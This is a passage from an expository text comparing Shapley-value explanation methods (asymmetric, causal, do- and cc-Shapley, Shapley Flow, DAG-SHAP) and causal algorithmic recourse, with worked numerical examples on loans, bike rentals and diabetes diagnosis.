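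The time-ordered values show that the later steps add little once the first 25 are known, which spreading the credit evenly would hide. But the first 25 steps are not special, because each recording is an arbitrary snapshot and, as Frye and colleagues note, no part of it is systematically more predictive than another. Revealing the steps in reverse order would presumably have concentrated the credit on the last steps. The comparison also changes the value function as well as the ordering, because the ordinary values came from the marginal value function and the ASVs from the conditional one.

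Frye and colleagues also checked the EEG values against retrained models. When there is only one order, the intermediate terms cancel when the attributions are added, so the total for the first t time steps should equal the accuracy gained from those steps alone. They trained a separate classifier on the signal up to each time step and found that its accuracy closely matched this running total. An analyst could therefore estimate how much accuracy would be lost by dropping the later features, without retraining. This is good evidence for using ASVs to select features, but not for putting causes first, because the terms cancel in the same way in any order.

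### Credit for interactions

The argument against symmetry concerned features that duplicate each other's information, but two features can also reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. In that case, putting the cause first can deprive it of credit.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) noticed this while studying how to trace faults in mobile phone networks (*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*). A base station's configuration affects load and interference, which affect the quality of the radio channel and eventually the user's connection. Engineers looking for the root cause of a slow connection would naturally choose the distal weighting.

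To analyse it, Kelen and colleagues measured how much of the variance of a target T each feature explains when its turn comes. (Averaging the local attributions themselves would not help, because in regression the positive and negative ones cancel.) Write L(X1) for the variance that X1 explains alone and L(X1, X2) for the variance that the two explain together. Their interaction is

W = L(X1, X2) − L(X1) − L(X2)

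W is negative if the features duplicate each other and positive if they are more informative in combination. In any one order, the feature revealed first receives what it explains alone, and the second receives what it explains alone plus all of W. Putting a cause before its effect therefore means that the cause loses no credit when W is negative, but the effect receives all the extra credit when W is positive.

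One of their examples is T = (2X1 + 2X2)², where X1 and X2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplied out,

T = 4X1² + 8X1X2 + 4X2²

The two features play identical roles. Suppose X1 comes first:

1. With only X1 known, the middle term averages 0 and X2² averages 1, so the best prediction of T is 4X1² + 4.
2. The square of such a variable has variance 2. The prediction therefore has variance 4² × 2 = 32, which is the credit for X1.
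3. The sum 2X1 + 2X2 is normal with variance 8, and its square has variance 2 × 8² = 128. Knowing both features determines T completely, so X2 receives the remaining 128 − 32 = 96.

X2 gets three times as much credit as X1, 96 compared with 32. Each squared term contributes 32 to the variance, and the product 8X1X2 contributes another 64, which all goes to X2 because it comes second in the ordering. Weighting both orderings equally would give each feature 64.

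For T = X1·X2, whichever feature comes second in the order explains all of the variance. If X1 comes first, for example, it explains none, because the expected product is 0 for every value of X1 until X2 is known.

Kelen and colleagues also give a version with a real causal link, because one could object that nobody would impose a causal order on independent features. Let X2 = X1 + 2Y, where Y is independent noise of variance 1, and let T = (X1 + X2)². Substituting for X2 gives T = (2X1 + 2Y)², and once X1 is known, learning X2 is the same as learning Y. X1, now the root cause, again gets a credit of 32, and its effect X2 gets 96.

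A better defence of ASVs is that zero is the right attribution to X1 for T = X1·X2 if the attribution is supposed to measure what X1 tells us before X2 is known. Lee and colleagues adopt a version of this behaviour as an axiom. When a reward requires several players together, their "maximal support" axiom gives credit only to those in the group whom no other member has to follow. That may suit the valuation of copied data, where a later contributor has to add something to an existing stock. But if two conditions were both necessary for a fault, giving the earlier one no credit would mislead an engineer looking for the root cause.

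Heskes and colleagues show that ASVs can also depend on a causal link that has no effect. They consider a neural network that computes XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. All four combinations of inputs are equally likely, so the average output is 1/2, and it remains 1/2 when only one input is known. For a case with output 1, weighting both orderings equally gives each input 1/4. If the analyst instead declares that X1 causes X2 with a strength of zero, the ASVs become 0 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, although neither the data nor the network has changed.

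Heskes and colleagues confirmed the jump in simulations, doing 100 runs at each causal strength and training a network on 100 data points in each run. Frye and colleagues remarked about the census data that features placed first receive at least as much attribution as they would under equal weighting. The example contradicts this, because its first feature loses all its attribution.

The jump occurs because the distal weighting either permits an order or excludes it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, propose a softer rule that keeps every order possible, but the stronger the causal priority, the less weight it gives to an order that places an effect before its cause. For XOR, the attributions would move gradually from 1/4 each towards 0 and 1/2 as the assumed priority grew. The evaluator would still have to choose how quickly the weights change,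 which Lee, Tang and colleagues treat as a preference, not something to estimate from data. The feature revealed last would also still receive the bonus for interactions.

### Interactions in real data

Kelen and colleagues found the same pattern in data on violent crime in 2,215 US communities. Alone, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58 per cent of the variance in crime rates, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.22 per cent. Together they explained 22.70 per cent, more than the sum of their separate shares, even though the two features are highly correlated (r = 0.79). If the marriage feature comes first, the age feature receives 22.70 − 9.22 = 13.48 per cent, nearly double what it explains alone.

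Kelen and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration and tested on about 220 communities, a tenth of the data set, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also measured all 7,626 pairs of features in the data and found interactions of this kind in a large portion of them. Interactions like those in the textbook examples therefore do occur in real data, but these results do not show how often an interaction would change the ranking of features in a full explanation.

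They propose using ASVs with generalised additive models, which predict the target from a sum of separate functions of the features:

f = f0 + f1(X1) + ... + fn(Xn)

Such a model can fit complicated curves but cannot represent a product such as X1·X2. Kelen and colleagues prove that in the best possible additive model, the variance two independent features explain together is the sum of what they explain separately, so their order makes no difference. They also prove that for dependent features in the same model, W cannot exceed −2 times the covariance of their parts of the prediction. W is therefore negative when those parts tend to rise and fall together, and the feature revealed second cannot gain a bonus.

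For T = (2X1 + 2X2)², an additive model gives each feature 32 and leaves the 64 that comes from the product unexplained. For T = X1·X2, it gives both features zero. In the crime data, an additive model with the same two features explained 10.83 per cent of the variance. The marriage feature receives 3.25 per cent when it comes second, and the age feature receives 1.61 per cent when it comes second, both well below what each explains alone.

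The remedy can still fail when the two parts move in opposite directions. Let A and B be independent with variance 1, let T = A, and let

X1 = 0.1A + B

X2 = 0.1A − B

Each feature alone is almost entirely noise and explains about 1 per cent of the variance of T. When the features are combined, the noise cancels, and 5X1 + 5X2 equals T exactly. The first feature revealed therefore gets about 1 per cent of the credit and the second about 99 per cent, even though the model is linear and hence additive. Kelen and colleagues consider the example unnatural because both features have to contain the same large noise term, and they found nothing like it in their data sets.

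Additive models can also be less accurate. The difference was small in the crime data, where an additive model left 40.6 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 38.0 per cent for an unrestricted model. It was larger for air pollution in five Chinese cities, where the figures were 83.3 and 62.5 per cent. Grouping related features and allowing interactions within each group can recover some of the lost accuracy. Replacing a model already in use raises a more basic problem. The additive model would have its own attributions, so a person refused by the original model would learn about a different one.

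For classifiers, Kelen and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), because probabilities do not add up simply even when the underlying evidence does. Frye and colleagues explained probabilities in their census experiment, so some of the credit it assigned to features may reflect that choice of scale.

The largest test used 19.3 million rows of data from a mobile network, with 78 features in ten groups, to predict download speed. Network experts drew the causal graph. Even this complete graph allowed 1,134 orders of the groups, but different orders often begin with the same groups, so Kelen and colleagues had to train only 62 models.

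The full unrestricted model reduced the variance from 93.35 to 41.28. Only 2.80 of that reduction required interactions between groups, and most groups received similar credit from the additive and unrestricted models. One exception was the group describing network dimensioning, whose credit rose from 0.84 in the additive model to 1.59 in the unrestricted model. This difference might lead an expert to look for an unexpected interaction.

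The figure of 2.80 comes from comparing two complete models, so it would be the same if every arrow in the graph were reversed. Kelen and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret the modest differences as a sign that the causal order is correct and that there are no confounders.

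## The case for modelling interventions among features: causal Shapley values

Asymmetric Shapley values bring in causal knowledge through the order in which features appear. Heskes and colleagues argue that this knowledge belongs in the value function instead, which they define as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The unknown features respond to the known ones as they would in the world. Every ordering of the features keeps equal weight, so all four Shapley axioms hold, including symmetry.

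Unlike Janzing and colleagues, Heskes and colleagues choose not to separate a model's inputs from the real-world features they represent. They argue that marginal Shapley values ignore root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features, and that people don't usually assign responsibility this way. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about what an explanation of a prediction should cover.

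In the running example, setting income to −2 lowers expected savings to −1, so v({1}) = −2. The causal values are −1 for income and −5 for savings, the same as the conditional values, but only because the bank's function ignores income. Suppose instead that the function is f = X1 + 2·X2, and that income and the noise in savings are normally distributed with variances 4 and 1. People with savings of −3 then have an average income of −3, and the applicant's score is −8.

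| Value function | v({1}) | v({2}) | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| Conditional | −4 | −9 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| Causal | −4 | −6 | −3 | −5 |

The conditional version uses savings to infer income, which reverses the causal direction. When savings come before income in the feature order, savings of −3 make the expected income −3. Learning that the applicant's income is −2 then raises the expected score from −9 to −8, so a below-average income gets a positive contribution. The causal version avoids this because setting savings leaves expected income at its average.

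### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can influence the prediction by itself or by changing other features, and the causal value function makes it possible to separate the two. Take any order of the features. Let S be the features before feature i, and R those after it. When i's turn comes, two things happen: its actual value x_i replaces an unknown one, and the features in R adjust to the new value. Heskes and colleagues insert a halfway state between the two, in which x_i is in place but the features in R have not yet adjusted:

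direct effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]

indirect effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The halfway state cancels when the direct and indirect effects are added, so they sum to the feature's whole contribution in that order. Averaging each effect over the orders splits the feature's Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

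Under the marginal value function, the distribution of the features in R doesn't depend on the values of the others. The two terms of the indirect effect are therefore equal, so the indirect effect is zero and marginal values contain only direct effects. Conditional values also split into direct and indirect parts, but the "indirect" part measures the information a feature carries about the others, which may be unrelated to its influence on them.

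For f = X1 + 2·X2, the split works out as follows:

- When income comes first, it has a direct effect of −2 through its own term in the function. It also lowers expected savings to −1, which gives an indirect effect of −2.
- When income comes second, the direct effect is again −2. The indirect effect is zero, because savings are already fixed.
- Savings have only a direct effect, which is −6 when they come first and −4 when they come second.

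Averaged over the two orders, income therefore gets −2 for its direct effect and −1 for its indirect effect, and savings get −5. These values differ from the effects an experiment would measure. Lowering someone's income from average to −2 would lower the model's output by 2 points directly and by another 2 through lower savings. The Shapley value counts the indirect effect in only one of the two orders, so averaging halves it.

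### Four causal stories behind one correlation

To compare the methods, Heskes and colleagues take a model that ignores its first feature, f = β·X2. Both features average zero, and the expected value of X2 for cases with X1 = x1 is α·x1. Four different causal structures can produce the same data:

- Chain: X1 causes X2. Season affects temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals.
- Fork: X2 causes X1. Season is now the second feature and temperature the first, and the model predicts hotel occupancy.
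- Confounder: a hidden factor causes both, as in the example of obesity and sleep apnoea. The model predicts hours of sleep.
- Cycle: each causes the other. Heskes and colleagues describe this as the more common view of obesity and sleep apnoea.

Since f uses only X2, v({2}) is β·x2 in every structure. The value of v({1}) is αβ·x1 in the chain and the cycle, where setting X1 changes X2, and 0 in the fork and the confounder, where it does not.

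Only three patterns of attribution are possible, in which X1 receives none, half or all of αβ·x1 and X2 receives the rest of β·x2. The running example is the chain with α = 0.5 and β = 2, so its numbers can replace the symbols. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* shows which pattern each method produces. Each cell below gives the attribution to X1, then X2.

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
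|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, −6 | 0, −6 | 0, −6 | 0, −6 |
| Conditional | −1, −5 | −1, −5 | −1, −5 | −1, −5 |
| Asymmetric (conditional) | −2, −4 | 0, −6 | −1, −5 | −1, −5 |
| Causal | −1, −5 | 0, −6 | 0, −6 | −1, −5 |
| Causal, causes first | −2, −4 | 0, −6 | 0, −6 | −1, −5 |

The marginal and conditional rows do not vary, because neither method uses causal information. Asymmetric values get the fork right by putting X2 first. They get the confounder wrong, because neither feature precedes the other and the method falls back on the correlation. If family wealth were the only link between income and savings, a pay rise would not change savings, yet asymmetric values would still attribute −1 to income. The confounder column is the strongest reason in the table to change the value function, since neither order gives the right answer in every case, and one order works here only because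 f ignores X1.

The last row combines both ideas, which Heskes and colleagues regard as independent choices. It differs from ordinary causal values only in the chain, where they think the better choice depends on context. One psychological theory holds that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which suits averaging over all orders. Another holds that people mainly blame the first cause in a sequence of events, which suits putting causes first. Weighting all orders equally is also safer when the assumed causal links may be wrong, because it avoids the jump in the XOR example.

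### From a partial order to a calculation

A complete causal model would let an analyst simulate any intervention, but few analysts have one. Even a correct graph and unlimited data may not be enough, because hidden confounders can make it impossible to work out the effect of an intervention from observations. Heskes and colleagues therefore require only a partial order of the features and one further judgement about each group of features the order leaves tied.

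The judgement concerns why the features in a group are correlated beyond what earlier groups explain. If a hidden common cause is responsible, setting one member leaves the others unchanged. If the members influence one another, setting one shifts the rest. The resulting structure is a chain graph, in which arrows run between groups and undirected links join the members of each group. Their theorem gives the distribution of the unknown features after an intervention:

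P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π P(unknown members | earlier groups) × Π P(unknown members | earlier groups, known members)

The first product is over the groups with confounding, and the second is over all the others. Every factor on the right-hand side is an ordinary conditional distribution, which an analyst can estimate from observational data.

Suppose a loan model has the groups {age}, {income, rent} and {savings}, in that order, and only income is known. To compute v({income}), the software would:

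1. Draw an age from the data, regardless of the applicant's income.
2. Draw a rent that is typical of that age. If the analyst has said that income and rent influence each other, the rent must also be typical of the applicant's income.
3. Draw savings that are typical of that age, that rent and the applicant's income.
4. Run the model on the result, repeat many times and average.

Information flows from earlier groups to later ones and sometimes within a group, but never backwards. So income has no effect on the age drawn in step 1, although the two are probably correlated in the data.

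The older methods are special cases of causal Shapley values. If all features are in one group, the theorem gives marginal Shapley values when the group is confounded and conditional values when its members influence one another. Keeping only the orders that put causes first, with no confounded groups, gives the asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues. So anyone who interprets marginal Shapley values as effects in the world is in effect assuming that every correlation among the features comes from hidden common causes.

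The formula allows for confounding within a group but not between groups. Its proof treats setting an earlier feature as equivalent to observing it, which is valid only if nothing hidden affects both that feature and a later one. If hidden family wealth raises both income and savings, and income also raises savings, neither way of grouping them is right. Putting income and savings in separate groups ignores the effect of wealth on both, and putting them in one confounded group ignores the effect of income on savings.

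Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) had difficulties with the format in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, where they explained the decisions of a neural network that moves a lever with a robot arm. One of the network's eight inputs, the lever's target angle, has no causal link to the others, but the software still required a place for it in the order. They put it first and assumed that the estimated links to later features would be near zero. The format also could not express that two features affect a third without one affecting the other, so they had to specify that the arm's joints affect its gripper, which they doubted.

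In the *shapr* software, three settings cover all five rows of the table above: the causal order, a yes-or-no confounding label for each group, and a switch for excluding feature orderings that put effects before their causes. Causal values take more work to compute than marginal ones because someone has to estimate how the features vary together, but in principle they take no more than conditional ones. In practice, *shapr* draws each case in several steps, and the repeated sampling slows down its more flexible estimators. It also cannot combine causal values with its regression-based shortcuts, which predict v(S) without drawing cases.

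### Two days at 13 °C

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on 2011 and 2012 data on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on seven features: the number of days since the start of 2011, two variables for the time of year, and temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity. They put the number of days first in the causal order, then the two time-of-year variables, which they treated as confounded, and then the four weather features, which they treated as unconfounded. They estimated the joint distribution of the features as a multivariate normal.

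They then picked two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature and similar predictions. The October day was 13 °C, with a prediction of 6,117 rentals, and the December day was 13.27 °C, with a prediction of 6,241. That temperature is cool for October and mild for December.

| Method | Main explanation of the two predictions |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Temperature, in much the same way on both days |
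| Asymmetric | Season |
| Causal | Both season and temperature, with a different balance on each day |

Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because it distinguishes a chilly autumn day from a mild winter one. They draw on Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. The normal temperature depends on the season, but marginal Shapley values compare every day with the same year-round average.

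The comparison shows that the choice of method can change the explanation of a realistic, nonlinear model. It is weaker evidence that the do-operator matters, because the asymmetric values in this study were almost the same whether they used the conditional or the causal value function. The contrast between "season" and "both" therefore comes mainly from how the methods weight the feature orderings. A rerun on the same data in *shapr* showed the same pattern, with the two asymmetric versions emphasising season and the symmetric ones emphasising temperature. But the rerun left out the symmetric causal version, which Heskes and colleagues recommended.

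The study also did not ask users which explanation they found natural or useful. Heskes and colleagues say that user studies should establish how far causal values meet practitioners' needs. Remman and colleagues report that causal values agreed better with human intuition about their robot, but they were relying on their own knowledge of the task. When the arm pushed the lever, causal values gave more credit to the joint angles, while marginal values gave more to the distance between gripper and lever. They found the causal values more sensible because the network controls the joints and has to know where they are. However, they had placed the joints earlier in the causal order, which they say is why the joints received more credit. Because the explanation reflects causal assumptions they supplied themselves, their agreement with it is weak evidence that other people would find it intuitive.

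### Crediting links instead of features

Causal Shapley values split income's indirect effect between income and savings, so income gets credit for only half of it. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that a feature can lose importance merely because the graph includes other features along the same path. They therefore credit the links of the causal graph instead of its features.

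They illustrate the problem with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, which both affect whether the pavement is wet, but the model uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal values assign no credit to the season, although changing it would change the prediction. In their example, asymmetric values assign it all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal values divide the credit between the season and the sprinkler.

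In Shapley Flow, each link carries a feature's value to one of its effects. The method compares the actual case with a background case, such as a typical applicant. When a link is removed, the effect receives the background value of its cause. The method adds the links in many different orders and averages the change in the prediction that each link produces.

Suppose the background case is the average applicant, and the graph shows the noise in savings as a separate cause. For the original bank model, f = 2·X2, the links then receive:

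- income to savings: −2
- noise to savings: −4
- savings to score: −6

Any cut that separates the original causes from the score crosses links that add up to −6. A cut just before the model crosses only the last link and matches the marginal description of the program. A cut just after the original causes crosses the other two links and matches the asymmetric attributions. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret the dispute between the two camps as a disagreement about where the "model" begins. Everything between the cut and the score counts as part of the model, so with the second cut, the way people accumulate savings is part of what is being explained.

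However, adding up the links that leave each feature to get one number per feature counts some effects twice. The links leaving income total −2 and those leaving savings total −6, which makes −8 for a score of −6, because the same 2 points pass through both features. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticise Shapley Flow for this and for treating intermediate features as if they had no influence of their own. The separate noise term above avoids the second problem, but only if someone can work out its value for each person.

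Their own method, DAG-SHAP, also intervenes on links. Each intervention fixes the value that a feature passes to one of its effects and leaves the feature's other links unchanged. DAG-SHAP averages each link's contribution over the orderings in which the links into a feature come before the links out of it, then adds up the contributions of each feature's outgoing links. In the running example, it sets the link from income to savings first, which lowers the expected score from 0 to −2. Setting the link from savings to the score then lowers the expected score to −6. Income therefore gets −2 and savings −4, and no effect is counted twice.

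These are also the asymmetric values. The methods differ when features interact, because DAG-SHAP can reveal a cause's direct link to the prediction after that of its effect. The cause can therefore receive some of the credit for the interaction, which it never does under asymmetric values. This is only a partial remedy, because with one causal link between two features, three sequences of links are possible, and the effect's direct link comes last in two of them. Even if the causal link between the features had zero strength, the XOR credits would change from 1/4 each to 1/6 for the cause and 1/3 for the effect.

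Sun and colleagues list four properties and say that only DAG-SHAP has all of them. One of the four, exogeneity, requires that a feature get credit only for influence it did not inherit from its causes. This requirement determines in advance whether income or savings should get the 2 points that pass through both, so someone who prefers to split the points between the two features would not accept the list as a neutral test.

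Tracing causal links among features does not always identify the reason for one person's result either. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her because she is a woman, without checking her score. Suppose half the applicants are men, half have good credit, and sex and credit are unrelated. The approval rate is then 1/4. Either fact about Alice alone lowers her chance of approval to zero, so each receives a Shapley value of −1/8. Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all give this equal split, because the do-operator changes nothing when the features are unrelated.

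Urbaniak and colleagues think that only Alice's gender explains why she was refused the loan. Their alternative varies some facts while holding others fixed. Here it holds fixed that Alice never failed a credit check, and a man who had not failed one would have received the loan. They average over many choices of what to hold fixed. The calculation needs a full probabilistic causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, which is much more than a partial order.

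### Attributing the outcome itself

Do-Shapley values attribute the real outcome Y, such as repayment, to the features, using v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. The other methods above explain the output of a given model.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* makes do-Shapley values easier to compute by exploiting redundant interventions. If income affects repayment only through savings, setting both has the same effect as setting savings alone. Witter and colleagues group all sets of features that must give the same result and evaluate each group once. With d features, the number of groups ranges from about d to 2^d, depending on the graph. In the graphs they learned from real data sets, the number typically fell well between these limits.

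The graph also determines whether the effects can be identified from observational data. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known graph in which the effect of intervening on any set of features is identifiable. Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of intervening on each feature alone is identifiable without assumptions about the form of the equations, so is the effect of intervening on any combination. With 20 features, this requires 20 checks instead of more than a million.

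Do-Shapley values have nothing to offer when the features are effects of the outcome. Diagnosis is often like this, as in the example of the patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test. Martin and Haufe give it the equation

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where G is the glucose reading, C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, which 15 per cent do. Carbohydrate averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Changing the breakfast or the glucose reading would not give anyone diabetes, so both do-Shapley values are zero.

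Consider a patient with G = 140 and C = 100. From the reading alone, the probability of diabetes is 61 per cent. Once the breakfast is known, it falls to 2 per cent, because a healthy person would be expected to have a reading of 125 after such a meal. Breakfast alone leaves the probability at 15 per cent. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is therefore

½ (15 − 15) + ½ (2 − 61) ≈ −30 percentage points

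Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population but negatively related among people with the same glucose reading, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

To prevent it, Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values ("cc" stands for causal context). They observe the feature of interest but set the features that serve as its context, so each contribution becomes

E[Y | X_i, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

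Setting the glucose reading breaks its connection with both diabetes and breakfast. Breakfast then gives no information about diabetes in either order, so its value is zero. Setting breakfast does not change what glucose indicates about diabetes, so glucose keeps its conditional value.

The table gives this patient's attributions in percentage points, for a model that returns the correct probability. The prediction is 13 points below the average.

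| Method | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −30 | +17 |
| Causal | −35 | +23 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −13 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +17 |

Causal Shapley values make breakfast look even more protective than conditional ones do, and Martin and Haufe criticise them for this. The negative value is wrong as a claim about diabetes, but it correctly describes the model, which returns a lower probability for a given reading when the breakfast was larger. The cc-Shapley values, by contrast, cannot serve as shares of this prediction because they do not satisfy efficiency. They total +17 for a patient whose predicted risk is below average.

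In a second synthetic example, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, while cc-Shapley values restored the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also predicted the level of one protein from seven others in a real data set with a known causal graph. One of the seven, PKC, has a slight positive association with the target on its own. Conditional values gave it a mixed or even negative relevance, while cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. This is a success if a feature should be judged by its association with the target on its own. That standard is plausible when accounting for the other features creates a false relationship, but not when features really work in combination.

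Asymmetric values pass the breakfast test, but Martin and Haufe found that these values treat causes and effects of the outcome inconsistently. In both the chain X → M → Y and the chain Y → M → X, X helps to predict Y but adds nothing once M is known.

- In the first chain, X comes before M. It receives E[Y | X] − E[Y], which is generally not zero.
- In the second, M comes before X. X receives E[Y | X, M] − E[Y | M], which is zero.

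If diabetes raises blood glucose and glucose causes thirst, thirst would get no credit in a model that diagnoses diabetes, however well thirst alone predicts the disease. The cc-Shapley value of X is half of E[Y | X] − E[Y] in both chains, because X has no context in one of the two orders.

To achieve this consistency, the method needs a causal graph that includes the outcome as well as the features, with no hidden confounders. Martin and Haufe's version also requires fitting two models for every combination of feature and context. With 20 features there are more than ten million such combinations, so larger problems would need approximations, which they did not study.

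## The case for planning actions without attributions

Some researchers treat recourse as a decision problem for a refused loan applicant. They list the actions open to the applicant, predict how each would change the model's output, and look for the easiest one that turns the refusal into an approval. The search needs the function f, a way to predict the consequences of an action, and a measure of how difficult each action is. It does not need to assign each feature a share of the score.

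### From a nearby profile to a feasible change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the simplest version in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation of this kind gives new values for some variables, holds all the others constant, and reports the different result. Ideally it changes as little as possible. If x is the applicant's profile and x′ is a candidate alternative, the search is

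minimise distance(x′, x), subject to f(x′) reaching the threshold

The search needs no causal knowledge, and Wachter and colleagues stress that a company can give such explanations without revealing how its algorithm works. According to the survey by Karimi and colleagues, organisations favour these explanations because they comply with the EU's data protection law and are easy to understand.

Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result. The last purpose is the hardest to achieve, because the closest approved profile may belong to someone five years younger, a change the applicant can't make.

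Ustun, Spangher and Liu dealt with this problem in 2019 for linear classifiers. They searched for a change δ instead of a profile, gave each change a cost, and allowed only feasible changes, so that nobody would receive advice to become younger or change race. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) restate the problem in *Algorithmic Recourse* as

minimise cost(δ), subject to f(x + δ) reaching the threshold and δ being feasible

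For the applicant in the running example, the answer is to raise savings by 3. The bank's function is f = 2·X2, so raising income while savings stay at −3 leaves the score at −6. The search would therefore never return a higher income as the answer.

### The cheapest intervention

Karimi and colleagues object to the expression x + δ because it assumes that someone who makes the changes in δ will end up with exactly those changes. They prove that this is generally true only if the changed features don't affect other features. Otherwise the person would have to keep the other features fixed, which may be impossible or may take effort that the cost function leaves out.

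They illustrate the waste with an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The bank lends if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, so the applicant is $25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation might suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this population save 30 per cent of their salary. A rise of $10,000 then also adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts for $15,000, and the applicant reaches the threshold. The rise needed is 13 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

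Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need another 0.5 of income. But if people spend a fraction α of any extra income, the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α) more. At α = 0.8 that is 2.5, five times the naive figure, and at α = 1 no increase is large enough.

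Karimi and colleagues therefore search over interventions. Let A be a set of interventions and x_A the profile this particular person would have after carrying them out. The problem becomes

minimise cost(A), subject to f(x_A) reaching the threshold and A being feasible

Finding x_A takes three steps. For the refused applicant, with X1 = −2, X2 = −3 and X2 = 0.5·X1 + noise, they are:

1. Infer the noise terms from the person's actual values. Savings of −3 with an income of −2 imply a noise term of −3 − 0.5·(−2) = −2.
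2. Intervene. To test a rise of 6 in income, replace the equation for income with X1 = 4 and leave the equation for savings as it is.
3. Recompute everything downstream, using the same noise. Savings become 0.5·4 − 2 = 0, and the score becomes 2·0 = 0, which is enough for approval.

Suppose that a unit of savings costs the applicant 3 in effort and a unit of income costs 1.

| Action | Income after | Savings after | Score | Cost |
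|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| Raise savings by 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Raise income by 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Raising income costs less, even though income is not an input to the model. Each unit of savings takes two units of income to produce, so the income plan costs less whenever a unit of savings costs more than twice as much as a unit of income. If a unit of savings cost 1.5, raising savings directly would cost only 4.5, making it the better plan. The function and the causal model determine which actions work, but choosing among those actions also requires knowing what each would cost this applicant.

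The calculation also depends on the kind of action a person takes. Setting savings to 0 with the do-operator would keep them at 0 whatever happened to income, but people more often add to what they have. For example, someone who borrows from family to raise a bank balance will normally go on saving part of their salary. Karimi and colleagues model this as an additive intervention, which keeps the original equation and adds an amount to it.

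A causal model also allows finer distinctions about what is feasible. A person can act directly on a bank balance, but a credit score changes only as a result of other actions, so the search should let the score change without recommending that anyone change it directly. Race cannot change in either way. Karimi and colleagues add that if a feature cannot change, the search must also rule out changing its causes.

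They tested the method on a German credit data set, with a graph linking gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The older method recommended waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This plan required 42 per cent less effort. For 50 refused applicants, the older method's recommendations required on average 39 per cent more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree.

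Karimi and colleagues prove that when their causal model is correct, the lowest-cost intervention cannot cost more than an action derived from the nearest counterfactual, so the direction of this result was known in advance. The percentages measure the size of the saving in one data set, where nobody carried out the recommended actions. They were calculated using equations fitted by linear regression and a cost function that Karimi and colleagues chose.

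### Noise terms that change

Step 1 assumes that a single observation reveals a person's noise terms, and step 3 assumes that these stay the same afterwards. Plečko and colleagues question both assumptions.

They show the first problem with two models of a feature W that depends on X. In both, W = U when X = 0, where U is noise distributed symmetrically around zero. When X = 1, one model has W = 1 + U and the other has W = 1 − U. Because U is symmetrical, the two models produce the same data in every observational study and every experiment. Suppose a refused person has X = 0 and W = 0.5, and needs W to reach 1. Changing X to 1 raises W to 1.5 in the first model but leaves it at 0.5 in the second. Whether advice to change X would work therefore depends on which model is correct, and no amount of such data can show that. Choosing equations that simply add the noise, as in the running example,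 means assuming that the first model is correct.

Plečko and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later after going to office hours. The student's ability is the same at both attempts, but sleep and stress may differ. To account for this, they split each noise term into a lasting part and a circumstantial part that may change after the person acts.

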